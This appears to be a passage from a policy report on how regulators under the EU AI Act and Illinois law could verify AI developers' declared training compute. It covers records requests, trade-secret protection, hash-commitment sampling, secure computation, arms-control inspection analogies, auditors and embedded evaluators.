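Article 91 applies only to the model's developer. The Commission cannot use it to make a cloud firm hand over a bill or a utility hand over meter readings, although a dishonest developer would find these records hardest to alter. The Commission can ask the developer for its own copies and for permission to contact the cloud firm. If the developer refused and the information was necessary, the Commission would have grounds to fine it.

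This works only for a provider the Commission already knows about. If the example developer bought the omitted hours from a second cloud firm, the Commission wouldn't know which firm to ask, and Article 91 gives it no power to ask every cloud firm whether it had served this developer. A law requiring compute providers to answer that question would solve this problem. Heim and colleagues proposed record-keeping duties of this kind, but the AI Act doesn't contain them.

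A foreign site is less of an obstacle if the developer sells in Europe. The developer is accountable for its records wherever they are, and the Commission can threaten its access to the market. American state laws also apply abroad. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any major developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use. Neither European nor state law helps much when an unrelated foreign company owns the data centre and its government forbids it to cooperate.

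Some companies divide development among several legal entities, so that it is unclear which one the law applies to. According to a 2025 blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, this has limited effect because the AI Act assigns roles by who actually controls the work. To prove who had control, the Commission would still have to obtain contracts and internal messages.

### What compute records give away

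Developers have reasons to guard these records. A rival who learned that a model took 8.4e24 FLOP and 14 trillion tokens to train could divide the FLOP by six times the number of tokens and find that the model has 100 billion active parameters. If the rival also knew the accelerator-hours, it could calculate hardware utilisation (40%, for example), which shows how good the company's training software is. Job dates suggest when the next model will appear. Inference hours indicate how much customers use the service, and a cloud provider's records may identify other customers on the same machines.

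Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, to ask only for data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the result as a set of audiences that get smaller as the information gets more sensitive. Providers therefore cannot lawfully cite confidentiality to refuse the Commission a compute figure, though confidentiality may justify limiting who else sees it.

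In fine proceedings, if a cloud firm had voluntarily given the Commission its bills, the accused developer would have a right to see that evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full documents, under terms that forbid them to pass on the contents. The Commission may require them to read the documents at its own premises, and in exceptional circumstances it may withhold a document. A company that calls everything a trade secret has to justify the claim for each document. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

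### Learning less from the same records

A reading room still lets a person see everything. Other methods let the verifier reach a conclusion while seeing less.

| Method | What leaves the developer's control | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Notes and conclusions | Available in European fine proceedings |
| Cleared auditor | The auditor's opinion | Available to the Commission; required in Illinois from 2028 |
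| Aggregated answer | A total, or "above" or "below" the threshold | Common in energy statistics |
| Commitment with sampling | The entries the verifier picks | Research prototypes |
| Secure computation | The result of an agreed calculation | Used for pay data, with no known use for compute |

A developer can commit to a scheduler log much as it would to a checkpoint. It hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and gives that final hash to the verifier. The verifier picks entries at random, and the developer reveals each one along with the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. For a log with a million entries, that takes about 20 hashes per entry. The developer must add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against its hash. A verifier who samples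 130 of 108 million accelerator-hours then learns only about the jobs behind those 130 hours. Like any sample from the developer's own list, this one would miss any hours the developer left off the list.

Secure computation could help with omitted hours. Suppose two cloud firms don't want to show anyone their sales to the developer. Each splits its figure, in millions of hours, into two random parts and sends one part to each of two separately run computers:

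| | First computer | Second computer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cloud firm | 9.00 | −3.17 | 5.83 |
| Second cloud firm | −4.00 | 6.50 | 2.50 |
| Total | 5.00 | 3.33 | 8.33 |

Neither computer's column reveals a firm's figure on its own, but the two columns' totals add up to 8.33 million, which the verifier can compare with the declared 5.83 million. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the random parts reveal nothing about the size of the original number. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to calculate pay gaps without showing one another their payrolls. For compute, every relevant cloud firm would have to take part, and the method would not detect a firm that entered a false figure. Because the method removes much of providers' commercial reason to object, it would fit best with a legal duty on them to answer.

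### Inspections under arms treaties

Weapons inspectors have dealt with similar concerns for decades. Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that extended nuclear inspections, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial or weapons-related secrets, but the arrangement must still let inspectors establish that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. No state had requested such an inspection by the mid-2020s. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, or governments may have considered requesting one too hostile.

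A compute inspector could work in the same way. The developer could cover screens that show code, and the inspector could choose racks at random and read only serial numbers and job times. European law has no equivalent of a challenge inspection for an undeclared data centre.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy where to attack, so states prefer no agreement. This trade-off is milder for compute checks when the secrets are commercial and the checker is a regulator, not a rival. It also depends on what the developer has to prove. To show that a model was trained with less than 1e25 FLOP, a developer can reveal a reliable upper limit and keep the exact number of parameters secret. Developers close to the threshold need more accurate evidence,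 so they have to reveal more of their records than others do.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to non-public information at leading AI companies. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. Most compute checks available today, such as a confirmed bill or a sampled log, resemble the lower levels. A check that could withstand a forged log would need measurements taken during training.

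An evaluator who works inside the company could collect some of them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator with access to the cluster would notice that the example developer's run lasted 34 days, not 24, before anyone could edit the log. But the commitments are meant for overseeing safety, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement. People who spend months in an office also tend to grow sympathetic to their colleagues, which is one reason the European emissions rules require auditors to rotate.

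The European Union and Illinois have different rules on independence. When the European Commission appoints an expert, it considers shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. In Illinois, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company or receive pay that depends on the result, according to Latham & Watkins. An auditor can meet the Illinois conditions and still have a reason to please the company, because it hopes to be hired again. The European test could exclude many of the people who know most about training large models, because they have recently worked with a developer.

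### Objections to wider access

Cost is the easiest objection to assess. At $2 an hour, the 8.33 million accelerator-hours in the example claim cost about $16.7 million. Re-running 100 of the declared run's 2,100 segments takes 278,000 accelerator-hours and costs about $556,000, or 3.3% of the $16.7 million. Checking a bill costs far less. A company that can train such a model can afford these checks, especially if the regulator reserves the expensive tests for claims near the threshold. Staff time may be the larger burden, and a small regulator may lack people who can read the records.

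The security objection is more serious, because an inspector's copy of the weights or training code is another copy that thieves could steal. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that a Commission spokesperson gave no specifics when a journalist asked how the Commission would protect access to advanced models. The Commission has since begun building its own secure test environments, and its procedural rules require it to assess experts' security before appointing them. In Illinois, auditors' access is also subject to reasonable security protocols, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). For most compute checks, though, it is better to leave the weights with the developer. An invoice, a chip count or a meter reading contains no weights, and a verifier can re-run segments of the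 training on the developer's own machines.

Companies also worry about how a government might use such broad powers. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that its draft procedure needed stronger rights of defence, better protection for models and more legal certainty. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the same draft for clarifying how the Commission could scrutinise models. The final rules give a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But these safeguards apply only after the company has handed over its records. A narrow first request would address more of the concern. To test the example claim, the Commission could first ask for the dates of the run,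 the number of chips and a list of every compute provider, and demand job logs only if the answers did not match an outside record.
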